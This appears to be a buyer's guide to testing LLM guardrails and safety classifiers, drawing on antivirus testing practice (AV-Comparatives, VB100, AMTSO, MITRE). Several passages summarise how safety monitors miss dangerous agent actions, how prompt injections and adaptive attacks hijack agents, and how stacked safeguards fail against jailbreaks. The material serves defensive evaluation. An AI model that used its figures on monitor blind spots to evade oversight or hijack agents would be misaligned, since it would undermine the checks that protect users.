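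A company can save money by using a cheap check to decide which items to send to an expensive one. *Escalate or Close* (2026), a study of attacks on websites, puts the cost of checking ten million web requests a day at $93,000 a year with one model, Jev, and $614,000 with another, Clef. A set of fixed rules can rank the requests and send only the most suspicious fifth to Jev. But this cut detection of recent attacks from 98% to 73%. The combined system caught only 29% of attacks that bypass a login, because the rules gave most of them a score of zero and didn't send them to Jev.

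### Several guardrails in series

Vendors and security guides often recommend adding more guardrails, on the theory that one will catch what another misses. With two guardrails, the application can block a prompt if either one flags it, which reduces misses but adds false positives, or only if both do, which has the opposite effect.

Suppose the company in the example buys two guardrails, each of which detects 98% of attacks and flags 0.5% of harmless prompts. If their errors are independent, the chance that both miss an attack is 0.02 × 0.02, or 0.04%. The chance that at least one flags a harmless prompt is 1 − 0.995², or about 1%. A third guardrail would reduce misses to about one every three years, but the company would block about 15,000 harmless prompts a day.

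Errors are rarely independent, because an attack that hides its meaning from one guardrail may hide it from another. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the exact formula for two layers that see the same input. If their miss rates are m₁ and m₂ and the correlation between their misses is r, then:

Chance that both miss = m₁m₂ + r√(m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂))

The table applies this to the example, with the same correlation for false positives as for misses.

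| Block if | Correlation | Attacks missed per day | Harmless prompts blocked per day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The only guardrail flags | – | 2 | 5,000 | 1.9% |
| Either flags | 0 | 0.04 | 10,000 | 1.0% |
| Either flags | 0.5 | 1.0 | 7,500 | 1.3% |
| Both flag | 0 | 4.0 | 25 | 79% |
| Both flag | 0.5 | 3.0 | 2,500 | 3.7% |

With a correlation of 0.5, blocking a prompt when either guardrail flags it lets through one attack a day instead of one every 25 days. Blocking only when both flag it also loses most of its advantage, because the guardrails tend to flag the same harmless prompts.

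In Anthropic's experiment, the testers and the automated check tended to miss the same dangerous commands. The check let through 116 of the 1,053. If their errors had been independent, the testers would have caught about 16 of those 116, but they caught six. Using both would have raised detection only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Requiring two flags can still work well when the second check is more careful. In the earlier test described in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, a fast first stage had a false-positive rate of 8.5%. A slower second stage re-examined only the flagged actions and cut that rate to 0.4%. However, it also raised the miss rate from 6.6% to 17% on 52 real cases of the agent overstepping its instructions.

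Alotaibi and Ahmed also attacked a stack of seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, a small open model that is easy to jailbreak. The strongest safeguard, a classifier for harmful text, let 3% of attacks succeed when used alone. All seven together let 2% succeed, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. But on 100 harmless prompts written to resemble the harmful ones, the share that got no answer rose from 26% with the classifier alone to 83% with the full stack. The stack refused 23 prompts that no single safeguard had refused, because some safeguards changed the text or instructions that others then worked with.

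Without the classifier, the other six safeguards let 57% of attacks succeed. When the six were tested separately, 47% of the harmful requests got past every one of them, which would have been the predicted rate for the six together. Much of this overlap seems to arise because the model answers some harmful requests more readily than others, whichever safeguard is in place. The exact figures may not apply to commercial guardrails around a stronger model, but a buyer can't assume that a stack of safeguards will perform as its parts did in separate tests.

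Guardrails that examine different information are less likely to miss the same attacks. Anthropic's action check examines the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the web pages the agent has read, so an injection on a page can't reach it directly. In a test Anthropic commissioned, none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models with this protection on. But attacks on Anthropic's latest models without the protection succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average, so the extra layers had almost no successful attacks left to block.

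## How to run an acceptance test before buying

An acceptance test is a trial that a product must pass before the buyer commits to it. A buyer who has narrowed the choice to two or three guardrails can run each one on prompts from their own application and measure both error rates. Most of the work is collecting and labelling the prompts, since running them takes minutes or hours.

### Write down what the guardrail must catch

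The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* describes a five-step process for evaluating safeguards against misuse. It is written for companies that develop AI models, but the first step also suits a buyer. That step is to turn each rule in a usage policy into a requirement, so that a ban on using the model for cyberattacks becomes a requirement that the safeguards prevent such use. The requirement should also describe the expected attackers. The buyer of an email assistant might require the guardrail to flag instructions that strangers hide in incoming mail, assuming they can try as often as they like but can't see the guardrail's scores.

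The requirement also has to specify how to label doubtful cases, such as a harmless request written in the form of a jailbreak. Otherwise, labellers will each decide these cases differently.

The buyer should set the pass marks at this stage, for example at least 85% detection with fewer than 0.5% of harmless prompts flagged. If the marks are set after the results are known, the buyer can easily choose ones that a favourite product meets. Serious harms need their own marks, because an average can hide poor detection of them. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, tested an AI agent on five malicious tasks, ranging from sending an innocuous email to stealing files and demanding a ransom. According to CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, the attacks succeeded 57% of the time on average, but the rate varied widely between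 tasks.

### Sample and label harmless traffic

The harmless prompts should be a random sample from the application's own logs, covering several weeks and including only one prompt from each conversation. If the application isn't live yet, prompts from a staff pilot are the best substitute. Generic prompts can give a badly misleading false positive rate. Unit 42, for example, took most of its harmless prompts from four public datasets, on photography, general knowledge, maths and Python code. In that test, most of Platform 3's false positives were maths questions, which hardly matter for a hotel's booking assistant.

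Logs contain personal data, so the buyer should replace names and account numbers with invented ones before sending anything to a vendor.

Two people should label every prompt separately before any product is tested on it, and the buyer needs a rule for resolving their disagreements. Mariaccia and colleagues had GPT-4 sort their prompts first, then required two reviewers to agree on every borderline or harmful one and to discuss any disagreement. They acknowledge that using GPT-4 for the sorting may have given it a slight advantage when they tested it later, so a buyer shouldn't use a candidate product to help label the prompts.

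Waibl and colleagues also had two people approve each prompt in their main test of harmful requests. They expect that the borderline cases they left out would have raised false-positive rates. A buyer can put such cases in a third group and report its results separately, which avoids labeling them arbitrarily or inflating the score by leaving them out.

The share of prompts on which two labellers agree is a poor check on their work when harmful prompts are rare. Two labellers who each marked a random 2% of prompts as harmful would agree on 96% of them. A more informative check is to take the prompts that at least one labeller marked as harmful and count how many both marked.

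Labelling errors also matter more at low false-positive rates. If a set of 600 supposedly harmless prompts contains three attacks and a product flags only those three, its false-positive rate appears to be 0.5% instead of zero. Labellers should recheck the flagged prompts together with some unflagged ones, without knowing which are which, because rechecking only the flagged prompts can correct errors only in the product's favour.

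### How many harmless prompts are enough

If a product's true false-positive rate is f, the chance that it flags none of n independent harmless prompts is (1 − f)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% when f is about 3/n. A buyer who sees no false alarms in n prompts can therefore be 95% confident that the true rate is below 3/n. To support a claim of "below 0.5%", the buyer needs about 600 prompts with no false alarms, and to support "below 0.1%", about 3,000. Each false alarm increases the number of prompts needed to support the same claim.

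| False alarms seen | Prompts needed for "below 0.5%" | Prompts needed for "below 0.1%" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 600 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 950 | 4,750 |
| 2 | 1,260 | 6,300 |
| 5 | 2,100 | 10,500 |

At 20 seconds a prompt, labelling 3,000 prompts takes each person about 17 hours.

Six hundred prompts is a minimum, and a good product can easily fail to reach the bound. A product with a true false-alarm rate of 0.1%, a fifth of the claimed rate, has only a 55% chance of producing no false alarms in 600 prompts. A few false alarms don't disprove the claim either. A product with a true rate of 0.5% would produce three on average, and seven or more about 3% of the time. Seven or more false alarms are therefore good evidence that the claim doesn't hold on the buyer's traffic, while one to six are inconclusive.

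Published results often leave out this uncertainty. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* lists inaccurate measures of uncertainty among the faults of common benchmark reporting. A 95% confidence interval usually has two ends, with a 2.5% risk of error at each, so its upper end is slightly higher than the bounds in the table. For Platform 1's one false alarm in 1,000, the interval runs from about 0.02% to 0.56%. By the table's bound, the result just supports "below 0.5%" but falls well short of supporting "below 0.1%". Several guardrails had a false-positive rate of 0.0% on the 300 plain requests in BELLS-O, and Waibl and colleagues point out that the true rate could still be as high as 1.3%.

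The same calculation works for attacks. In BELLS, LLM Guard caught none of about 30 harmful prompts in each of nine categories. Its true detection rate in any one category could still be nearly 10%, but even that is too low to be useful, so 30 prompts were enough for a decision. Choosing between products that catch 85% and 92% would take more prompts.

### Collect attacks the vendor hasn't seen

The buyer also needs a set of attacks, since a product that blocks nothing would pass a test on harmless prompts alone. The attacks should be new to the vendor, which might otherwise have trained on them. A NIST programme applies this principle by testing AI models on blind data, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. Mariaccia and colleagues keep their full dataset private, partly to stop vendors from gaming the benchmark. A buyer can draw on past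 incidents, staff-written examples, and public prompts rewritten for the application. Mixing sources limits the effect of any one writer's habits.

Once the buyer sends a prompt to a vendor's server, the vendor may see it. Holding back half of the attacks leaves the buyer with unseen ones for the next test.

Rewriting a few attacks in hundreds of ways produces a large test set, but the variants aren't independent. If a guardrail doesn't recognize one request as harmful, it may miss most variants of that request, and a single weakness then counts as hundreds of misses. The automated tool in BELLS-O produced 8,233 attacks from only ten harmful requests. Waibl and colleagues calculated a design effect of about 53, which means the results were only as precise as those from about 155 independent attacks (8,233 divided by 53).

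The standard approximation for the design effect is 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of variants per request and ρ is the correlation between results on variants of the same request. With about 823 variants per request, a correlation of about 0.06 gives a design effect of 53. The researchers' jailbreak set, with 620 harmful requests and about nine variants of each, had a design effect of 1.8. A buyer with time to prepare 500 attacks will learn more from 250 requests with two variants each than from ten requests with 50 variants each.

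The harmless prompts from the same automated tool are all versions of one sentence, so the researchers gave no confidence interval for them. Logs can have a milder form of this problem if a few heavy users wrote most of the prompts.

### Fix the settings and run every product on the same prompts

The buyer should record each product's version, settings and test date, and test all the candidates within the same few days. The buyer should use the type of account it intends to pay for. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a technical report from the research organization GovAI, recommends separate results for each major way of deploying a model, because a model's safeguards may differ between platforms and access tiers.

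Some products don't return a verdict on every prompt, so the buyer has to decide before the test how to count missing verdicts. When Waibl and colleagues used the general model gpt-oss-20b as a guardrail for harmful prompts, it gave no usable verdict on 19.7% of them, mostly because it refused to answer. The counting rule can greatly change the measured error rate. Claude Sonnet 4.6 has a false-positive rate of 14.4% on disguised harmless requests if the tester counts a stop by Anthropic's own safety classifiers as a flag, and 3.5% if the tester leaves those prompts out. The best rule for a buyer is to count a missing verdict according to what the application would do. If the application would block the user, a missing verdict on a harmless prompt is a false positive.

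Adding prompts is usually more useful than repeating the whole test. In BELLS-O, each system's accuracy had a standard deviation of at most 0.74 percentage points over five runs on harmful content. The limited number of prompts caused more uncertainty than the differences between runs did.

### Compare detection at the same false-positive rate

Suppose product A catches 92% of attacks and flags 4% of harmless prompts at its default setting, while product B catches 85% and flags 1%. The comparison is unfair because A is set to flag more. A buyer who can tolerate flags on only 1% of harmless prompts can raise A's threshold until it meets that limit. If A then catches only 80% of attacks, B is the better product for that buyer.

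The buyer splits the harmless prompts in half, using the first half to set each product's threshold and the second to measure the false-positive rate it produces. Using the same prompts for both would make the result look better than it is, because the threshold would fit the quirks of those prompts. Some products offer only a few named levels instead of a score. The buyer can run these products at every level and compare the closest levels.

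The buyer should also check how many bad actions the tool catches at false-positive rates just above and below the chosen one. When OpenAI tested its prompt injection guardrail, the version running on the small model GPT-4.1 nano caught none of the bad actions at a false-positive rate of 1%, but its precision figures imply that it caught 80% at about 1.5%. In a test with 500 harmless samples, the difference between those two rates is only two or three false positives.

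### Decide whether the difference is real

In Unit 42's test, Platform 2 blocked 112 of 123 jailbreaks (confidence interval about 85% to 95%) and Platform 3 blocked 114 (about 87% to 96%). The intervals overlap almost entirely, but checking for overlap is a poor way to compare two products on the same prompts because it doesn't account for some prompts being easy for both products and others being hard for both.

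McNemar's test uses this information by counting only the prompts on which the products disagree. The number of attacks that only the first product caught is b, and the number that only the second caught is c. If the products are equally good, each disagreement is like a coin toss, and the test gives the probability, p, of a split at least as uneven as the one observed. With 25 or more disagreements, comparing (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c) with a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom gives a good approximation of p.

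Unit 42 doesn't publish its results prompt by prompt, but the totals are enough to set a lower limit on p. At best, Platform 3 caught everything Platform 2 caught and two more. If the platforms were equally good at detection, two prompts that only one of them caught would both go to the same platform half the time. So p is at least 0.5, and the test gives no reason to think that Platform 3 detects more.

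Platform 1 flagged one harmless prompt that Platform 2 allowed, and Platform 2 flagged six that Platform 1 allowed. If both platforms were equally prone to false positives, a split at least this uneven would occur 12.5% of the time, so even this sixfold difference isn't firmly established. Platform 3's 131 false positives are far too many to be due to chance.

The paired test can also find differences that the intervals hide. Waibl and colleagues ran it on 1,100 harmful prompts.

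| Compared with Qwen3Guard 8B (94.9% detection) | Detection rate | Only Qwen3Guard caught it | Only the other caught it | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PolyGuard-Qwen | 92.9% | 34 | 12 | 0.002 |
| Ministral 3B | 92.9% | 46 | 25 | 0.018 |

PolyGuard-Qwen and Ministral have the same detection rate, and both of their intervals overlap with Qwen3Guard's. But the evidence that Qwen3Guard is better than PolyGuard-Qwen is stronger than the evidence that it is better than Ministral, because its results differ from PolyGuard-Qwen's on fewer prompts and those differences are more one-sided.

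The researchers accepted only the first difference as significant. Comparing five systems involves ten pairs, and at the usual cutoff of 0.05, ten independent comparisons of equally good systems would show at least one false difference about 40% of the time. They therefore divided the cutoff by ten, to 0.005. A buyer with three candidates has three pairs, so the cutoff would be about 0.017. A difference that fails the test may still be real, but the buyer can reasonably choose on price or speed.

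### Ask outside testers how hard they tried

All of this measures performance on a fixed set of attacks. Defences that scored well on fixed benchmarks have failed once attackers could adapt to them, according to *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026).

CAISI measured this effect on an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The strongest existing attack hijacked the agent 11% of the time. CAISI and UK AISI then developed new attacks for that model on a random group of tasks and tested them on tasks they had held back. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time. These figures describe the model's own resistance, not a separate guardrail's, but a guardrail's score on old attacks has the same limitation.

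A buyer with a lot at stake can hire a red team, a group of testers who try to defeat a system as an attacker would. Help Net Security's *Picking an AI red teaming vendor is getting harder* reports that buyers often struggle to tell whether a red-teaming vendor can examine realistic behaviour or only runs a packaged set of jailbreak prompts. OWASP's free guide, *Vendor Evaluation Criteria for AI Red Teaming Providers & Tooling*, lists good and bad signs in a vendor. The testers' tools also have to match what the buyer most wants to protect. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, compares this to a bank testing its security, where lockpicks help a team test the doors but may expose a team that is trying to trick the staff.

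The buyer should ask how many hours the testers spent and how skilled they were. Without this information, a report that they got through means little. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a public competition in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents running on 13 leading models. They succeeded at least once against every model, but the number of successes differed sharply between models. A report of "no bypass found" also means little if the testers spent only an afternoon looking.

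The testers should spend similar effort on each candidate. In the competition, attacks that worked on the more robust models often worked on weaker ones, but the reverse wasn't true. A team that developed its attacks on the weakest product and reused them on the others would make the others look safer than they are.

The report should also state what access the team had. Testers who can see the guardrail's scores and settings will probably find weaknesses faster than those who see only a refusal, so their results are closer to a worst case. The buyer can then judge which level of access is closer to that of the attackers named in the requirements.

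The number of attempts matters too. When CAISI attempted each of its five malicious tasks 25 times instead of once, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. A useful report gives both rates for each type of harm.

Red-team results should be kept separate from the fixed-test error rates. Red-team testers choose attacks they expect to work, so their success rate doesn't estimate the miss rate on ordinary traffic. UK AISI treats red-teaming and tests on existing datasets as different types of evidence. OWASP's *AI security testing* likewise separates checks against acceptance criteria on a test set from tests of whether a model withstands attack. UK AISI also recommends having third parties either gather the evidence or assess what the developer has gathered.

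Buyers have less official guidance than developers do. CAISI's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduces a draft on testing language models. The best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, explicitly excludes safeguard testing and red-teaming.

### Try the winner on live traffic, then keep testing

The buyer should run the winning product in log-only mode before letting it block anyone. In this mode, the product records its verdicts but the application does not act on them. Any existing guardrail should stay on in the meantime.

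A trial in log-only mode gives a good check on false positives with almost no labelling. When attacks are rare, nearly all traffic is harmless, so the false-positive rate can't be much higher than the share of traffic the product flags. If it flags 7,000 of a million prompts, the rate is at most about 0.7%. Labelling a few hundred of the flagged prompts then gives an estimate of how many were real attacks. The trial also measures the delay to users, which published figures can't show because it depends on where the buyer's servers are.

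The trial provides almost no evidence about missed attacks. If the product lets through two attacks per million prompts, a reviewer who reads 10,000 unflagged prompts has only about a 2% chance of finding one. The buyer still has to use the attack set to measure detection.

UK AISI recommends a plan for regular reassessment because safeguards can become less effective as new jailbreaks appear. A buyer should repeat the test on a schedule, after any update the vendor announces, and after any major change to the application. Keeping the verdict on every prompt, not just the totals, helps the buyer judge how strong the evidence of a change is. Lakera Guard, for example, went from flagging about 48 of the 300 plain requests in BELLS-O to about 61. If it had flagged 13 new prompts and dropped none, McNemar's test would give a p of 0.0002, which is strong evidence of a change. If it had flagged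 40 new prompts and dropped 27, the totals would be the same but p would be 0.14. The buyer can also write the pass marks and the right to retest into the purchase contract.

### What a small buyer can learn from a few hundred prompts

A small company may manage only 300 harmless prompts and 100 attacks. At 20 seconds per item, two people can label them in an afternoon. The next table shows what various results would mean.

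| Result | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|
| Flags 0 of 300 harmless prompts | 0% to 1.3% |
| Flags 3 of 300 | 0.3% to 2.9% |
| Flags 60 of 300 | 16% to 25% |
| Catches 50 of 100 attacks | 40% to 60% |
| Catches 90 of 100 | 83% to 94% |

This is enough to reject a product that blocks a fifth of customers or misses half of all attacks, and independent tests have found several of each. It can't confirm a claim of "below 0.5%" or distinguish between the leading products. If time is short, the company should prioritize the harmless prompts, because published tests can give a rough idea of detection, but nobody else has tested the product on that company's customers. Even a business with 200 prompts a day would collect 3,000 in about two weeks of log-only use.

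Free tools can do much of the rest. Red Hat, a software company, demonstrates EvalHub, an open-source program that tests guardrails on public sets of attacks and harmless prompts. On a laptop, testing a guardrail made of fixed text patterns took about a minute, and a small trained classifier took just under three. EvalHub's "blocked recall" is the detection rate, and one minus its "allowed recall" is the false-positive rate. The patterns caught 16.5% of attacks and flagged 3.3% of harmless prompts, while the classifier caught 82.3% and flagged 2.3%. The median time per prompt was 14 milliseconds for the patterns and 45 for the classifier.

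OWASP's *AI Exchange* lists other free testing tools, including PyRIT, Garak and Promptfoo. For agents, CAISI has published its improved version of the AgentDojo test suite. Waibl and colleagues share their datasets on request.

Public prompts are familiar to some vendors, and the prompts' labels may not suit the buyer. In one dataset from Red Hat's demonstration, a prompt that merely asks the model to end its answer with "- Shakespeare" is labeled a jailbreak. Reading 50 examples before the test is a quick way to check whether the labels match what the buyer considers an attack.

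## How antivirus and endpoint security products are tested

Like guardrails, antivirus programs make two kinds of error. They miss some malware, and they block some harmless software. A vendor can raise the detection rate just by flagging more files, so a test of detection alone rewards overblocking. In 2008, eWeek's *The Anti-Malware Certification Problem* criticized WebWasher, which usually came near the top of detection tests but was so aggressive that false positives were a problem. Today AV-Comparatives, an Austrian lab, lowers a product's award for false alarms, and Virus Bulletin, a British one, fails any product that raises too many.

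### How AV-Comparatives gives its awards

For its *Malware Protection Test* (2026), AV-Comparatives ran 20 consumer products in March on Windows 11 with default settings. The lab used data on current infections to pick recent, common malware, and grouped similar variants so that no one type would dominate. It began with slightly more than 10,000 samples, then removed the oldest ones that every product had detected until 10,000 remained.

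The lab stopped collecting samples in early February, so vendors had about a month to learn to detect the samples, which raises scores. Dropping the samples that every product caught lowers every score slightly. The results are useful for comparing products, but they don't estimate the share of all malware that a product would stop.

Each product first scans the samples, offline and online. The lab then runs any file that the scans missed. If the product fails to prevent or reverse all of the malware's changes within a set time, the lab records a miss. If the product asks the user what to do, and the worst answer would let the malware change the system, the product gets half credit. A product's score depends heavily on the stage at which it is measured. Panda's product detected 56.1% of samples in offline scans and 88.2% in online scans, but it had stopped 99.17% after the lab ran the remaining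 files.

The lab also scans and runs a set of clean files. According to AV-Comparatives' *False Alarm Test September 2025* (2025), several false alarms on the same application count as one, and false alarms on questionable tools, such as programs for cracking software licences, don't count. The lab estimates how widely people use each wrongly flagged file. The March report gives the number of false alarms but not the number of clean files, so readers can't calculate a false-positive rate.

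The award depends on both results. The lab sorts products into four groups by protection rate, using a statistical method to find natural gaps in the rates, and then applies this table.

| False alarms | Group 1 (best protection) | Group 2 | Group 3 | Group 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 10 | Advanced+ | Advanced | Standard | Tested |
| 11 to 20 | Advanced | Standard | Tested | Tested |
| 21 to 40 | Standard | Tested | Tested | Tested |
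| Over 40 | Tested | Tested | Tested | Tested |

Eight of the 20 products got a lower award in March because of false alarms. F-Secure and TotalAV stopped the most malware but missed the top award.

| Product | Malware stopped, of 10,000 | False alarms | Award |
|---|---|---|---|
| F-Secure | 9,998 | 19 | Advanced |
| Kaspersky | 9,997 | 2 | Advanced+ |
| Microsoft | 9,993 | 3 | Advanced+ |
| Malwarebytes | 9,959 | 23 | Tested |
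| Panda | 9,917 | 54 | Tested |
| Trend Micro | 9,909 | 8 | Tested |

The lab was right to put F-Secure and Microsoft in the same protection group. F-Secure missed two samples and Microsoft missed seven, and even if Microsoft's seven included both of F-Secure's, McNemar's test would give a p-value of 0.06. The evidence for a difference in false alarms is much stronger. The counts were 19 and three, which gives a p-value below 0.001 whether or not the two products flagged any of the same applications.

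Ten of the 20 products share three detection engines. Avast, AVG and Norton use the same engine and had identical results, with three misses and nine false alarms each. A company that bought two of them for extra protection would probably gain almost nothing. Guardrail buyers face the same risk if two products rely on the same underlying model, so they should ask vendors which model each product uses.

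### How VB100 sets its pass marks

Virus Bulletin's VB100 is a pass-or-fail certificate for products that protect Windows computers. It tests whether a product recognizes malicious files without running them. An earlier version of the *VB100 Methodology* describes the basic procedure. A program downloads each file and saves it to disk while the product is active, then an engineer has the product scan the remaining files. A file counts as detected if the product intervenes in any way, such as by deleting it or refusing to open it, and as undetected if it comes through unchanged. Detecting a clean file counts as a false alarm.

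The required detection rate has fallen over the years, while the limit on false alarms has barely moved.

| Rules | Detection required | False alarms allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 100% of a public list of circulating malware | None |
| Version 1.3 | 99.5% | 0.05% |
| Current | 75% | 0.05% |

The 2010 rules come from Global Security Mag's *A third of anti-malware products fail to secure Vista Business Edition*, and the current ones from Virus Bulletin's *VB100 for vendors*. Products that pass also get a grade, from D at 75% to A+ at 99.5%.

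A 75% pass mark can be reasonable because, as Virus Bulletin's *VB100 FAQs* explains, file scanning is only the first of several layers, and a later one may catch malware that the scan missed. But if a false alarm in the first layer deletes a harmless program, no later layer restores it. The same reasoning applies to an input guardrail in front of a model that already refuses most harmful requests.

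Measuring such a low false-alarm rate takes a lot of clean files. Virus Bulletin uses about 100,000, picked at random from a larger collection of legitimate software, so a product can flag up to 50 and still pass. Emsisoft (2026) reports that in a June 2026 test, its product detected 1,963 of 1,977 malicious files (99.29%) and flagged none of 99,999 clean ones. Its true false-alarm rate on similar files is therefore very likely below 0.003%.

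Guardrail tests are much less precise. Unit 42 used 1,000 harmless prompts, so a single false positive would give a rate of 0.1%, twice the VB100 limit. Check Point advertises a rate "below 0.5%", a ceiling ten times the limit. Files and prompts aren't equivalent, and a company might accept more errors on one than on the other, but the comparison shows how low the false positive limit has become in a mature market.

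Vendors pay for VB100, and Virus Bulletin tests a product only with its maker's consent. To stop vendors from hiding bad results, it doesn't let them withdraw once data collection has started or turn a public test into a private one. But Virus Bulletin also sells private tests and suggests them to vendors who want to see how they would do before joining the public programme. A vendor that does badly in private can stay out of the programme, so readers can learn little from the list of certified products about the products missing from it.

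### What AMTSO's standard requires

The Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO) is a non-profit whose members include security vendors and test labs. Its members approved a draft testing standard in May 2017. The approval followed "several recent controversies in published tests", according to Global Security Mag's *AMTSO Membership Approves Major Step Forward in Testing Standards*. AMTSO's *Testing Protocol Standards for the Testing of Anti-Malware Solutions* (2017) specifies what testers and vendors must tell each other and how. It is a code of conduct for testing, so a lab can comply with it and still choose its samples badly.

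The VB100 test plan shows what compliance involves. Virus Bulletin (2025) gives vendors at least ten days' notice, during which they can send an updated version of their product and check how the lab has configured it. After the test, the lab discards unsuitable samples and sends each vendor a preliminary report, which the vendor has at least a week to dispute. The lab must also disclose how it funded the test and any material conflict of interest, and can't charge a vendor extra for being a test subject.

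A lab can run an AMTSO-compliant test on a product without the vendor's agreement. The entry for AMTSO's *MRG Effitas Q2 2026 360 Degree Assessment and Certification* (2026) lists two vendors as "participants", which have guaranteed rights under the standard in return for certain promises. It lists six others, including Symantec, only as "included". The lab gave notice on 20 May and started testing six days later.

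AMTSO checks compliance after a test and asks the vendors for comments. For the VB100 tests of April to June 2026, it invited 20 vendors to comment, according to AMTSO's *Virus Bulletin VB100 2026 Test Series* (2026). Surf Wiki, a mirror of Wikipedia, reports that some security researchers and testers object to vendors making up most of AMTSO's membership. The rights to notice and comment mostly benefit vendors, but they also help labs catch configuration mistakes that would mislead buyers.

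### The fight over testing without consent

The most bitter dispute over vendors' consent to testing involved NSS Labs, a testing company in Texas. CrowdStrike had paid NSS Labs for private tests of its Falcon product, then objected when the lab obtained Falcon through a reseller for a public test. In February 2017, CrowdStrike sued to stop the lab from publishing the results, arguing that the test was incomplete and broke its terms of use. A judge refused to block publication, and NSS Labs released the results.

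In 2018, NSS Labs sued CrowdStrike, Symantec, ESET and AMTSO under antitrust law. It alleged that the vendors had agreed to boycott labs that didn't follow AMTSO's standard, and that they used their contracts to prevent independent testing. In a 2019 settlement with CrowdStrike, NSS Labs retracted its results for Falcon and acknowledged that it hadn't turned on the product's prevention features. The antitrust case was dismissed, and NSS Labs closed shortly afterwards, according to Surf Wiki. The company is now active again.

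The retraction supports Virus Bulletin's argument that a fair test is hard to run against a vendor's will, although a lab might also retract a result to end an expensive lawsuit. But requiring consent lets the makers of the worst products easily avoid scrutiny. AMTSO's arrangement is a reasonable compromise for guardrails, because a vendor with notice can correct the settings but can't veto the test. The arrangement works only if the vendor's contract allows testing, and CrowdStrike's terms still forbid customers to publish performance data.

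### MITRE's tests without scores

MITRE, a US non-profit research organization, maintains ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques. It also runs ATT&CK Evaluations, which test endpoint security products, the tools that monitor computers for signs of an attack. A team re-enacts a known hacking group's methods step by step and records which steps each product detected and how much detail it gave. MITRE publishes these records without scores, ranks or winners, arguing that buyers have different needs and should look at the results that matter to them.

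Vendors supply the scores themselves. After MITRE's 2024 round, Palo Alto Networks and SentinelOne both advertised 100% detection. Such claims can be accurate but hard to compare, because each vendor chooses how to count. For example, a vendor can choose whether to include detections that came late or only after a change of settings. MITRE didn't test for false positives until 2024.

Microsoft, SentinelOne and Palo Alto Networks stayed out of MITRE's 2025 evaluation. Each said it wanted to put its resources into its products and customers. MITRE's chief technology officer, Charles Clancy, said that MITRE tries to make the test harder each year and planned to revive a forum for consulting vendors. The companies' explanation is plausible, since preparing for an evaluation takes a lot of engineering time, but a company that has already advertised a perfect result also has little to gain from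 a harder test.

Not publishing a score therefore didn't stop vendors from turning the data into "100%" claims in advertisements. AV-Comparatives' awards also simplify the results, but the lab decides how, rather than each vendor, and false alarms can lower any product's award.

### Established labs have begun testing guardrails

SecureIQLab, a security testing company in Texas, has registered a guardrail test with AMTSO. SecureIQLab's *AI Security CyberRisk Validation Methodology v1.0* (2026) lists 18 products under consideration, including ones from Check Point, Google, Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks. The lab pays for the test, though vendors can buy the right to use their results in marketing. A vendor can opt out only for limited reasons, such as a product that isn't yet generally available, and the final report will still list it as "participant, not tested" or "tested, not published".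 The AMTSO register entry of the same name (2026) gives a publication date of 20 July 2026, but no results seem to be public yet.

Eight of the test's 32 scenarios cover false positives. They include security training material that discusses jailbreaks, order numbers that look like passwords, 16-digit numbers that aren't payment cards, and long contracts that a guardrail might mistake for an attempt to overload the system. Guardrails tend to fail on harmless inputs like these, so these scenarios should reveal more than general chatbot questions would.

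The scoring is less promising, because a buyer can't read the score as a detection rate. A guardrail gets 100% for blocking and logging an attack, 75% for blocking it without a log, and 25% for logging it but letting it through, so a product that logged every attack and stopped none would score 25%. The plan also puts the false-positive scenarios under the same "security efficacy" heading as the attacks, without specifying how they affect the score.

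SecureIQLab has already tested one guardrail, F5 AI Guardrails, by running 19,679 attacks against it at F5's request. F5 advertises that the product stopped 99.3% of direct prompt injections and 95.7% of unsafe outputs, and says it had no part in designing or running the test. But F5's summary of the findings gives no false-positive rate, which makes the independent test much less useful to readers.

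NSS Labs released its own method for testing guardrails in April 2026. According to NSS Labs' *Zscaler Zero Trust Exchange Delivers Strong Threat Protection* (2026), the method covers eight areas, including prompt injection, data theft and the accuracy of policy enforcement, and uses hundreds of thousands of attack variations. Vendors don't see all of the test cases in advance. The lab tests each product on the features its vendor documents and doesn't intend to name a winner. This programme doesn't seem to have published any results either. *NSS Labs backs AI guardrail tests amid security fears* (Knowles, 2026) reports that F5, AWS and Microsoft supported the lab's white paper on such tests. All three sell guardrails, so the lab's reports should explain who paid for what.

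Labs don't agree on what counts as a low false-positive rate. NSS Labs tested a Zscaler service that filters companies' internet traffic and described 15 wrongly blocked items out of 4,098 as "very low". That is 0.37%, about seven times what VB100 allows.

AMTSO doesn't test products itself, but its draft *Guidelines for Testing of Agentic Security Products* (June 2026) covers how to test guardrails on agents. Under the draft, testers should report false positives separately so that an overall attack score doesn't obscure them. A guardrail gets no credit if the model refuses an attack on its own. Testers count detection and prevention separately, so a guardrail that raises an alarm while the harmful action goes ahead is credited only with detection. Because an agent may behave differently each time, testers should also repeat runs and report how much the results vary.

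### Where prompts differ from malware

A lab can usually tell whether a file is malicious by running it. Ransomware encrypts the owner's files and demands payment on any computer it can infect, and no customer wants that. AV-Comparatives can therefore test every product on the same 10,000 samples, and the results are relevant to nearly everyone.

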